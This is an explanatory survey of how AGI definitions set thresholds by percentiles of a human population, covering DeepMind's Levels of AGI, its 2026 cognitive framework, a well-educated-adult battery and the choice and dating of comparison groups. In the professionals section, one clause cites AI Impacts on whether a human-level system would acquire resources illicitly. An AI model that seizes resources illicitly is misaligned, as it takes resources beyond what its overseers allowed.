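# Defining human-level AI by percentile of a human population

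## What a percentile threshold is, and the AI frameworks that use one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how close the match must be and which people the system is compared with. Some set the threshold as a percentile. Under such a definition, a system might count as "competent" when it does better than half of a stated group of people, and "expert" when it does better than 90% of them. AI laboratories use these definitions to track progress, and survey organisers use them to ask forecasters when AI will reach a given level.

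How hard a percentile threshold is to meet depends on the population it refers to. Few adults can read a chest X-ray, so the 90th percentile of all adults is a low bar for a system that reads X-rays, while the 90th percentile of radiologists is a high one. Anyone writing a percentile definition, or judging whether a system meets one, needs to check the population first.

### Percentiles and fixed standards

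A score's percentile is the percentage of a stated group that scored lower. Suppose an editor plants 100 errors in a text and gives it to ten adults to proofread. They find 31, 38, 44, 49, 52, 58, 63, 70, 77 and 91 of the errors. An AI system finds 72, more than eight of the ten people, so it is at the 80th percentile of this group. Finding 53 errors would have put it at the 50th percentile, and finding 78 would have put it at the 90th. A system that improves from 78 errors to 91 stays at the 90th percentile because it still beats only nine people.

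The editor then gives the same text to ten people who proofread regularly. They find 60, 66, 71, 74, 78, 81, 85, 88, 93 and 97 errors. The system found 72, more than three of the proofreaders did, which puts it at the 30th percentile. If a definition requires the 50th percentile, the same score of 72 is high enough when the system is compared with the ten ordinary adults but too low when it is compared with the ten proofreaders.

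A percentile threshold is norm-referenced, meaning that it measures performance by comparison with other people. A criterion-referenced standard sets a fixed level of performance instead. In a driving test, for example, a learner who steers, signals and brakes correctly passes, however well other learners drive.

A percentile shows how a system compares with a group of people but not whether its work is good enough, so a system can meet a percentile threshold and fail a criterion, or the reverse. If a publisher needs 95 of every 100 errors caught, the system that caught 72 fails, as do all the ordinary adults and nine of the ten regular proofreaders. A system at the 90th percentile of the ordinary adults may still leave 22 errors in the text. Conversely, if ten clerks each copy 100 telephone numbers and all of them get 99 or 100 right, a system that gets 98 right beats none of them, though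 an employer might be perfectly happy with its work.

Some definitions of AGI are criterion-referenced and others are norm-referenced. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reviews nine definitions, including Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to give an AI system $100,000 and see whether it can turn the money into $1 million over several months. This is a criterion because the result doesn't depend on what human investors earn in the same period. Gary Marcus's proposal that a system should write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines is also a criterion. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of the field by the evaluation organisation, mentions two economic criteria, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a norm-referenced definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This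 definition compares AI with people but doesn't give a percentile or specify which people.

Norm-referenced standards have a large practical advantage because they don't require a definition of good enough performance. Nobody has written one for most mental tasks, but a tester can nearly always recruit some people and see how well they do.

### The five parts of a complete definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint on how institutions might judge claims that AGI has arrived, identifies at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The preprint also tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified under definitions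 based on task performance, but it was not certified under those based on psychological test profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result under economic definitions was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones selected the definitions and did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise only illustrates how the same evidence can lead to different verdicts under different definitions.

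A definition that uses a percentile has to state five things:

1. The population, meaning the group of people from which the percentile comes, described closely enough that a tester could recruit a sample of it.
2. The percentile, meaning the share of that population that the system has to outperform.
3. The tasks, along with the conditions under which people and system attempt them, such as time, instructions and tools.
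4. The aggregation rule, which turns results on many tasks into one verdict.
5. The date as of which the population counts.

The date matters because people's performance changes with schooling, practice and equipment. It is easy to overlook because a phrase like "skilled adults" seems to describe the same people in any year. If the ten regular proofreaders adopt checking software next year and each finds 80 errors or more, the system that found 72 drops from the 30th percentile to the bottom, even though it performs as well as before. If they come to rely on the software and lose the habit of close reading, the same system ranks higher against their unaided work.

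Morris and colleagues ask whether people in a human baseline should have tools. They argue that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids is uninformative, because the realistic alternative to the car is a driver who has some. The aids on sale change from year to year, so the baseline does too. A definition without a date could therefore mean that the system must beat people from the year the definition was written or people from the year of the test.

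### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The paper by Morris and colleagues also introduced the "Levels of AGI", the percentile scheme that later writers cite most often. The scheme rates a system on performance (depth), which is how it compares with people on a given task, and generality (breadth), which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. Generality is either narrow, meaning the system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills.

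| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems placed there | General systems placed there (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
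| 4. Exceptional (first called Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | The protein-structure program AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None |

There is also a level 0 for software without AI, such as a calculator. A later revision renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which Morris and colleagues thought captured the level better, but kept the same threshold. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) uses the old name, while *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, uses the new one. Paraphrases of level 5 also vary. METR describes it as outperforming all skilled humans, while the original definition is outperforming all humans. The difference matters little as long as the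 best performers at a task are among the people who have the skill.

Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer to a sample of adults who possess the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues give the example of English writing, for which a tester should compare the system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is a lower bar than the word "skilled" might suggest, since most adults in an English-speaking country are literate and fluent, but few of them write for a living. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, introduces the same rule by remarking that employers hire specialists, not randomly selected people, which suggests a much more select group. Both readings are possible because the rule does not specify how much of a skill a person must possess.

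Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule of comparing systems with skilled adults. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. But most people draw badly, and the rule calls for a comparison with adults who can draw. Against those adults, the same images might rank as Competent or lower. This does little damage to the scheme, because the paper presents its placements as approximate and leaves exact ones to a future benchmark. It does show how easily a comparison with skilled adults becomes a comparison with people in general when nobody has recruited a sample.

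The table also switches its comparison group from unskilled to skilled people above the Emerging level. A system leaves that level when it outperforms half of skilled people. The gap between the two standards is small for a task that nearly everyone can do, but large for programming, where a system can write far better code than someone who has never programmed and still remain at the Emerging level because it falls below the median programmer.

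Morris and colleagues had several reasons for preferring levels of AGI to a single endpoint. They modeled the levels on the standard ones for driving automation, which they believed had made clear discussion of policy and progress on self-driving vehicles possible. They wanted each level to have its own tests, risks and ways for people to work with the system. For instance, they expect economic disruption and job displacement at the Expert level, and place most concerns about existential risk at the two levels above it. They argue that defining levels makes policymakers more likely to attend to risks that arise well before the highest level.

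Levels also accommodate rival definitions of AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's leading language models were already AGI, which in this framework is a claim about Emerging AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter corresponds better to Exceptional AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches many of the other definitions they reviewed, including the one that Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, helped popularise two decades earlier.

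Of the five parts, the scheme fully specifies the percentile and partly specifies the population. Morris and colleagues say the tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, but they offer no benchmark. Their aggregation rule requires a system to reach the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks, and they decline to put a number on "most". They set no date for the population. *Defining AI Agents* recounts a further objection, raised by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel in 2025, that generality should have more than two values. They proposed five levels of it for AI agents.

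The ratings in the table describe the systems of September 2023, when Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. According to Todd, the 2025 update still rated AI as Emerging AGI, not Competent.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that moment, and perhaps to that model. The Live Science article *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar abstract environments. Astra scored 99.9% with a specialised layer of supporting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. In the higher-scoring test, it took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers did. The ARC Prize Foundation,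 the non-profit that runs the benchmark, denied that such a score proves AGI. The score would not place Astra on the DeepMind ladder either, because the benchmark covers one kind of task and the comparison of actions is with the average solver, not with a percentile of skilled adults.

### DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026

A second DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 16 March 2026), addresses the tasks and human figures that the Levels of AGI lacked. Its authors include Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe from the 2023 team. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving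 and social cognition, each draw on several of the building blocks at once. The list rests on the hypothesis that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad suite of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format and in difficulty for people, and be kept private so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, including the same instructions, response format and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each faculty and plot the ten results as a "cognitive profile".

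Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including the tools a developer has built in, because the model often can't be separated from the rest of the system. But if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They let the designers of each test decide how to handle such cases, but require at least that people get the same tools as the systems.

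They propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They also want to know how well systems will cope with real-world situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education.

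The cognitive framework uses one general sample of people for every task, whereas Levels of AGI (2023) uses adults who have the skill in question, so its comparison group changes with the task. Burnell and colleagues describe Levels of AGI as a first step towards their own work. They explain why they chose the new sample, but not why they departed from the old one.

For example, suppose that four of 100 adults with a secondary education read Portuguese. A system that translates Portuguese poorly, but better than people who cannot read it, beats the other 96 and stands at the 96th percentile. It may beat none of the four readers, in which case it is near the top of the human range on the 2026 sample but not even Competent under the 2023 rule. The two populations would give much more similar results for a task that every adult has practised, such as keeping a short list in mind. But specialist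 tasks are not marginal in the new framework, whose taxonomy includes legal, medical, financial and coding knowledge under memory.

*Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the framework a day later, omits the education requirement. It describes the baseline as a demographically representative sample of adults. A tester who works from the announcement will recruit a broader group than one who works from the paper, and the same system will probably rank higher against that group on tasks that reward education.

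Burnell and colleagues describe three possible patterns in the profiles, without attaching labels such as "Competent" or "Expert". A system that falls below the sample median on one or more faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world settings. One that exceeds the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many settings. One that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample captures the whole range of human ability. The framework sets no pass mark, so anyone who wants to define a milestone with it has to choose the percentile. The method does fix the date of the baseline, which describes the people the testers recruited in the year they recruited them.

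Much of the material for such a test did not exist when the framework appeared. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and thought many of the good benchmarks were too public to trust. To fill the gaps, Google opened a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests, offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four abilities and of executive functions. Burnell and Kelly set the closing date for 16 April 2026.

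### A well-educated adult and no percentile

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues define AGI without a percentile, as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its cognitive skills. To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. The theory divides cognitive ability into broad abilities, each containing many narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from it and weight each at 10% to reward breadth. A system that solves every task in every domain scores 100%, which counts as AGI. The paper reports results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

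| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In general knowledge, for example, common sense, science, social science, history, and culture are worth two points each. The definition specifies tasks but has no fixed dataset. Anyone can assess by hand whether a system solves the tasks, with help from the best benchmarks available at the time.

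GPT-5's total of 57% in the table is the share of available points it earned, not its percentile among well-educated adults or any other group. In that respect the definition is criterion-referenced. The tasks and the required level were chosen with well-educated adults in mind, but the score does not depend on how many people the system beats. Finding GPT-5's percentile among well-educated adults would require giving the whole battery to a sample of them and counting how many scored below 57%.

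Some of those adults would lose points on the battery, which includes calculus, keeping a musical beat and recalling the arrangement of a design after a delay. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want capabilities that well-educated individuals frequently possess, not the combined knowledge of all such individuals. "Frequently" sets the threshold here, as a percentile does in the DeepMind papers, but less precisely. A person may well have most of the abilities on the list but not all of them.

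A further difficulty is that many tests of human ability may not measure in a machine what they measure in a person. Morris and colleagues had warned of this in 2023, saying that researchers must first check whether such tests suit computing systems. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that, across four benchmarks, a single statistical component accounted for 92% of the variation between language models in 2023–2024, but only 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. The way abilities cluster in AI systems can evidently change from one generation to the next, whereas the ten domains reflect how abilities cluster in people. The paper also reports a case in which scores on human psychological tests failed to predict how language models would rank by their behaviour on matching tasks. The table remains a valid record of which tasks the two models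 could do, but this evidence weakens any inference from a domain score to performance on tasks outside the battery.

The domain scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 has full marks for reading, writing and mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of whom also worked on the definition, attribute the zero in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* to the fact that models stop learning once their training ends and start afresh with every session. They think that this gap needs a research breakthrough and that ordinary engineering can close the others. To quantify GPT-5's distance from people, however, they tend to use the average score of people who took a benchmark, which is a different standard from the well-educated adult. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, they compare GPT-5's 70.8% with a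 human average of 88.9%, and on MindCube, a test of spatial memory, they place its 59.7% below "average human scores". The essay does not describe the people behind these averages.

In August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the two in the table, so GPT-5's 57% should not be used as an estimate for current systems. In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in that forecast, but he did not give scores for them.

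## Choosing the population: all adults, educated adults or practitioners

The right population depends on the question behind the definition. Someone asking whether AI has the mental abilities of an ordinary person needs a different group from someone asking whether it could do an accountant's job. The main candidates are all adults, adults with a secondary education, people with the skill a task requires, professionals, and people who enter a contest or take an exam.

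### All adults

People who talk about "human-level" AI usually mean the level of people in general, and all adults are the closest match to that. The group is easy to define because a tester only has to choose a minimum age and a territory, whereas a tester who wants skilled programmers must first decide who counts as one. The group also stays the same from task to task, so if a system is at the 70th percentile in arithmetic and the 40th in reading, a reader can compare the two figures directly.

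Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, go further and argue for the whole population of the world, at every age. They object that AI researchers tend to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers, so "human level" means something different on each benchmark. They instead describe a test question by the share w of the world's people who would answer it correctly, and convert that share into a level, −log(w). If the logarithm has base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. They estimate a separate base for each ability. On these recalibrated scales, current AI systems stood higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. Nobody could make that comparison if the knowledge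 questions had been normed on doctoral students and the reasoning questions on schoolchildren.

All adults are a poor comparison group for specialised work such as the Portuguese translation described earlier, because most of them can't do it at all.

### Converting between skilled adults and all adults

A short formula shows how low the bar becomes. Suppose that a share s of adults have a skill, and take the score at percentile p among them, writing both as fractions. A fraction 1 − p of the skilled people reach that score, and they make up s(1 − p) of all adults. If nobody without the skill reaches it, everyone else falls short, and the score's percentile among all adults is

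1 − s(1 − p).

If 200 of a town's 10,000 adults (2%) have the skill, only 100 adults reach the skilled group's median, which is therefore the 99th percentile of all adults. Only 20 reach the skilled group's 90th percentile, which is the 99.8th percentile of all adults. The two percentiles of all adults differ by only 0.8 points, but five times as many people reach the lower one.

An AI system that beats 95% of the town beats 9,500 people. Since 9,800 people lack the skill, those 9,500 may all be people without it, and the system may be worse than all 200 who have it.

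The table applies the formula to skills of different rarity. The last column applies the formula in reverse for a system at the 95th percentile of all adults, assuming that every skilled person outscores every unskilled one.

| Share of adults with the skill | Skilled median, as a percentile of all adults | Skilled 90th percentile, as a percentile of all adults | Skilled 99th percentile, as a percentile of all adults | Rank among the skilled of a system that beats 95% of all adults |
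|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60th | 92nd | 99.2nd | 94th percentile |
| 50% | 75th | 95th | 99.5th | 90th percentile |
| 10% | 95th | 99th | 99.9th | 50th percentile |
| 2% | 99th | 99.8th | 99.98th | Below everyone |
| 0.1% | 99.95th | 99.99th | 99.999th | Below everyone |

The assumption can fail. On a multiple-choice test, some untrained people will guess well. And if "skilled" means holding a certificate, some people without one will be good at the task anyway. Let q be the share of unskilled people who fall short of the score. The percentile among all adults is then

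sp + (1 − s)q.

If 3% of the town's 9,800 unskilled adults reach the skilled median, q is 0.97 and the skilled median drops from the 99th percentile of all adults to the 96th.

The simple formula therefore gives the highest all-adult percentile to which a skilled percentile can correspond. A system that reaches that all-adult percentile must also have reached the skilled one, however well untrained people perform. A system that beats 99% of the town has at most 100 people above it. Even if all 100 have the skill, the system has beaten the other 100 skilled people, so it has reached the skilled median. If a system beats 95% of the town, the 500 people above it could include all, some or none of the 200 skilled people. Its rank among skilled people could be anywhere from bottom to top, and the only way to find out is to test some of them.

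### Adults with a secondary education

Burnell and colleagues chose educated adults for DeepMind's cognitive framework. The case for this group is strongest in a broad test of mental abilities. Many such tests require people to read instructions, handle numbers and sit through an exam, and adults with little schooling may score badly for those reasons alone. Educated adults still include most kinds of people and most occupations, at least in rich countries.

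It suits a general profile of what a system does well and badly, but not deciding whether to use the system for a particular job. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the work it will do.

The education requirement makes the standard harder to meet on schoolwork. Suppose 80 of 100 adults finished secondary school, and a system outscores 32 of those 80 and 18 of the other 20. The system is at the 50th percentile of all adults (50 of 100) but only the 40th percentile of educated adults (32 of 80). It would therefore meet a definition that requires median performance among all adults, but not one that requires it among educated adults.

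However, requiring a secondary education barely helps with specialist work. Suppose 80% of adults finished secondary school, and 2% of adults have a skill, all of whom finished secondary school. People with the skill then make up 2.5% of the educated group, and the median person among them is at the 98.75th percentile of that group, compared with the 99th percentile of all adults.

### People who have the skill

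Levels of AGI compares systems with practitioners, which avoids a trivially low bar because everyone in the comparison can do the task. This population suits a claim about one task, such as whether a system translates legal documents as well as people who can translate them. But the group changes with the task, so percentiles for different tasks are hard to compare. A system at the 60th percentile in both chess and cooking has outperformed two different groups of people, and one group may be much more practised than the other.

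The larger difficulty is deciding who has the skill. Morris and colleagues criticise an earlier definition of AGI, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, for leaving open "which people?" Yet they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 by comparing it with most people, not with people who can draw. Suppose 5% of adults can draw well enough to count as skilled. The Expert threshold, the 90th percentile of that group, is then the 99.5th percentile of all adults, whereas beating "most people" only places a system above the 50th.

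Another entry in the same table instead uses a comparison group far more select than adults who have the skill. AlphaFold counts as Superhuman because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists.

An experiment with a different image generator shows how much the choice of population can matter. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, asked 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists to imagine and draw pictures suggested by abstract shapes. A Stable Diffusion model made pictures from the same shapes, with or without a human participant's idea in its prompt. Then 255 people rated the pictures' creativity without knowing who or what had made them. The artists scored highest. When its prompt contained a human idea, the model scored about the same as the non-artists, so it was about average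 by their standard but below average by the artists'. Without a human idea, it scored clearly lower.

We can't determine DALL-E 2's correct level from these results, because the raters judged creativity rather than drawing quality and the study compared group averages rather than percentiles. But the results give reason to doubt that an image generator that beats most people also beats most artists.

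Skill also comes in degrees, so a definition has to say how much skill qualifies someone for the population. Suppose that the four lowest scorers among the ten regular proofreaders in the earlier example, who found 60, 66, 71 and 74 errors, are in their first year. The AI system, which found 72, beats three of these four, so it is at the 75th percentile of first-year proofreaders. It is at the 30th percentile of all ten and worse than each of the six experienced ones. A developer could truthfully report any of these results.

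The population needs to be chosen before anyone runs the test. Aguilera Briones warns that when the party making a claim about AGI also selects the benchmark, it both writes the test and certifies the result. Letting that party pick the population afterwards would give it the same power.

Which workers to compare a system with depends on its use. Novices are a reasonable reference for a system that will help beginners or take over practice-level tasks. Entry-level workers are the relevant comparison for an employer deciding whether to hire a new graduate or buy software. Mid-career workers are better for judging whether a system could do the work with little supervision, because someone else normally checks a beginner's work before it reaches a client.

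Years of experience are an imperfect guide. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, timed people on a small set of programming issues from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the people who maintained the code. Both groups were skilled programmers, but only the maintainers already knew the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A tester who compared the agents with "skilled programmers" could have reached quite different conclusions depending on which group they chose.

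The word "expert" is no more precise, as two other recent baselines show. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR recruits people for its software tasks mainly through its staff's professional networks. Recruits must pass a qualifying task and have either a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities or more than three years of relevant experience. They average about five years in the field. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems plan experiments, hired 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two researchers tried each task, and the best attempt became the "expert baseline".

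Taking the best attempt raises the standard again. The best of n people drawn at random from a group ranks, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way up that group, which is the 67th percentile for two people and the 83rd for five. TasteVal's rule is a sensible way to find out what strong researchers can achieve, but a system that falls just short of its baseline may still be better than the median member of an already select group.

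*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. For an "expert" baseline, developers must also give the field of expertise and the level of education or professional experience. The same details would be useful in a definition of human-level AI because testers would then know whom to recruit.

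### Employed or licensed professionals

Professionals are the natural population for questions about replacing labour, since employers would otherwise pay them to do the work. Who counts as a professional is also fairly objective, because a tester can check a licence or an employment record.

A percentile alone won't answer the labour question, though. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a page of definitions from a group that studies the future of AI, separates AI that matches a person at any cost from AI that does so for the same cost as a person. The second kind matters for the labour market and economic growth. A system at the 90th percentile of accountants will replace few of them if it costs ten times an accountant's salary. But AI Impacts suggests that the "any cost" version is the relevant one for how people will respond to human-level AI, or whether such a system would acquire resources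 illicitly.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, compares AI models' work with that of professionals. It covers 44 occupations, chosen as the mainly digital ones with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Experienced people in those occupations wrote the tasks, which came from their own work and took an average of seven hours to complete. Other professionals then compared a person's work with an AI model's without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, as good as or better than the human work. In updated results, the best model reached roughly 74%.

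These win rates are the share of pieces of work on which a model did at least as well as a person, so 74% does not mean that the model outperformed 74% of professionals overall. The people were also not typical of their occupations. Each had at least four years of experience, with an average of 14, and Patwardhan and colleagues looked for a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. A random sample of workers would probably have been easier to match.

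Even a random sample of a profession would be a selected group, because employers turn applicants away, licensing boards fail some candidates, and people who find the work hard often leave. Suppose the three weakest of the ten proofreaders, with scores of 60, 66 and 71, quit. The AI system that found 72 errors now beats none of the remaining seven, so it falls from the 30th percentile to the bottom. If instead the three best become managers and stop proofreading, the system beats three of the remaining seven and rises to the 43rd percentile. If the population is defined as "working proofreaders", the system's percentile can therefore rise or fall depending on who leaves the profession.

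Counting only the people who remain in a profession is not a problem for the labour question, because an employer can only hire from them. It does weaken a claim about human ability, because the profession may contain only a small share of the people who could learn to do the work well.

Comparing AI only with professionals also leaves out abilities that nobody is paid for. Morris and colleagues make this objection to defining AGI by economically valuable work. They give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples of abilities whose economic value may be hard to define, although they grant that creativity can sell books and emotional intelligence can help a chief executive. Most people comfort friends and learn new card games outside any profession, so a definition that draws only on professionals would have no reference group for either ability.

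Practitioners, meaning people trained in a task who do it regularly, paid or not, are a useful compromise. They include amateur chess players, volunteers who maintain free software, and people who translate for their relatives. But no register lists them, so the definition has to include a minimum amount of training and regular practice.

### Entrants to a contest or exam

Contests and exams provide a ready-made population. The organisers have already set the tasks, scored thousands of people under the same conditions and perhaps published the results. Entrants also have their own reasons to try hard, which a paid test-taker may not. Entrants are the only correct population for a claim about the contest itself, such as that a system would have finished in the top 10% of a programming competition.

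A percentile among contest entrants is hard to interpret outside the contest because the entrants chose to take part. Suppose 1,000 people enter an online competition and 400 of them submit something trivial. A system that beats those 400 and 100 others is at the 50th percentile of all entrants, but only the 17th percentile of the 600 who made a serious attempt. A demanding exam can have the opposite problem, since only people who have studied for years take it, and its median candidate may be exceptional by other standards.

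The mix of candidates can also vary between sittings of the same exam, for example when one sitting attracts more people who failed last time. A well-known dispute over GPT-4's rank on the American bar exam was about which candidates to compare it with. Besides, an exam tests only what examiners can put on paper in a few hours, so it takes further evidence to show that a system that outscores most candidates would also outperform them in the job the exam leads to.

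### Why the population needs a date

A group's skills can change over time, as with the proofreaders who adopted checking software. Its membership can also change, even if nobody's ability does. Suppose 50 of 100 adults have finished secondary school and a system outscores 20 of those 50 graduates, which puts it at the 40th percentile. A generation later, 80 of 100 adults have finished. The system outscores 24 of the 30 additional graduates, so it now beats 44 of 80 and is at the 55th percentile. Under a definition that sets the threshold at the median but doesn't date the population, the same system would fail at first and pass a generation later.

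Test norms go out of date in a similar way. Norms are the table that converts a raw score into a percentile, based on the people who took the test when its publisher drew up the table. Suppose a test's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the population's average rises by 6 points over 20 years, a system that scores 100 is still at the 50th percentile in the old table but at about the 34th percentile of people today.

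Old data are hard to avoid. Romero and colleagues want to know how a random member of "today's world population" would do, but some of their evidence comes from international school tests of 2003, 2009 and 2011. A pupil who was 14 in 2003 was about 37 when their paper appeared in April 2026. They therefore ask a language model to allow for forgetting after school, changes in ability with age, and differences in access to education. This is better than treating the pupils' results as those of today's public, but it gives an estimate for 2026 rather than a measurement.

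The year a population is sampled matters more now that people do much of their work with AI. METR bars AI assistants for most of its human baselines but allowed them in RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks. TasteVal gave its researchers an AI model to write their code but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. A skilled programmer in 2020 worked without such help, and in a few years it may be hard to recruit one who still does. A definition should therefore state the year and the tools people may use.

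A definition should also specify whether the population is fixed at a date or changes over time. A fixed population suits forecasts of a milestone because the target doesn't change. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, uses a reference date of 2025. But nobody can recruit the 2025 population in 2031, so someone has to test people near the reference date and keep the tasks and scores. A changing population is more useful to an employer choosing between an AI system and the workers available now.

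### Whether "human" is a well-defined comparison class

All of this assumes that a comparison with people can define a level of AI. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison that cannot serve as a theoretical definition. First, in his view, "the level of a human" has no definite reference point, because people differ in culture, upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed allowance of resources. Second, matching even an agreed human baseline would not show generality, because people are good at what their surroundings have required of them and fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

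Naming the population is a good reply to the point about human variety, because a percentile doesn't need people to be alike. The median score of Kenyan adults on a given test in 2026 is a definite number, however much those adults differ, and a tester can estimate it from a sample. The definition still has to state the tasks, how to combine them and the resources.

Majumdar's own definition leaves room for such a claim. He treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution that says how likely each task is to come up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. He accepts claims that specify all four. A human population isn't on the list, but it can enter through the measure of performance. Let the system's performance on a task be the share of the named population that it outscores, a number between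 0 and 1. His requirement of breadth can then read

Pr(share outscored ≥ 0.5) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over tasks drawn from the stated distribution and δ is the share of tasks on which the system may fall short. If δ is 0.1, the system must reach the population's median on at least 90% of tasks. This is much like the Competent level in Levels of AGI, with a number in place of "most". Majumdar has further requirements, including that the system adapts to new tasks and carries over what it learns, which a percentile definition may or may not adopt.

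His point about generality still holds after the reply, but it affects what one can infer from a percentile more than whether the percentile makes sense. One can ask whether AI does office work as well as most clerks without believing that clerks are general problem-solvers. But anyone who takes "human-level" to mean that a system can handle untested tasks needs more than a percentile, whatever the population.

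Majumdar also proves that changing the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict, by adding a task that the system fails. He describes the changes as arbitrarily small, but his proof needs the added task's share to be larger than δ. A system well above the threshold is safe from small changes. Suppose the definition requires a system to reach the median on 90% of tasks, and a system does so on 95%. If added tasks that the system fails make up 3% of the new mix, it still succeeds on about 92% and passes. If they make up 10%, it succeeds on 85.5% and fails.

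Replacing 3% of a reference population can move a system's percentile by at most 3 points, so a few wrongly recruited participants will rarely change whether the system counts as human-level. Narrowing the population from all adults to the 2% who have a skill removes nearly everyone, and can move the same system from the 95th percentile to the bottom.

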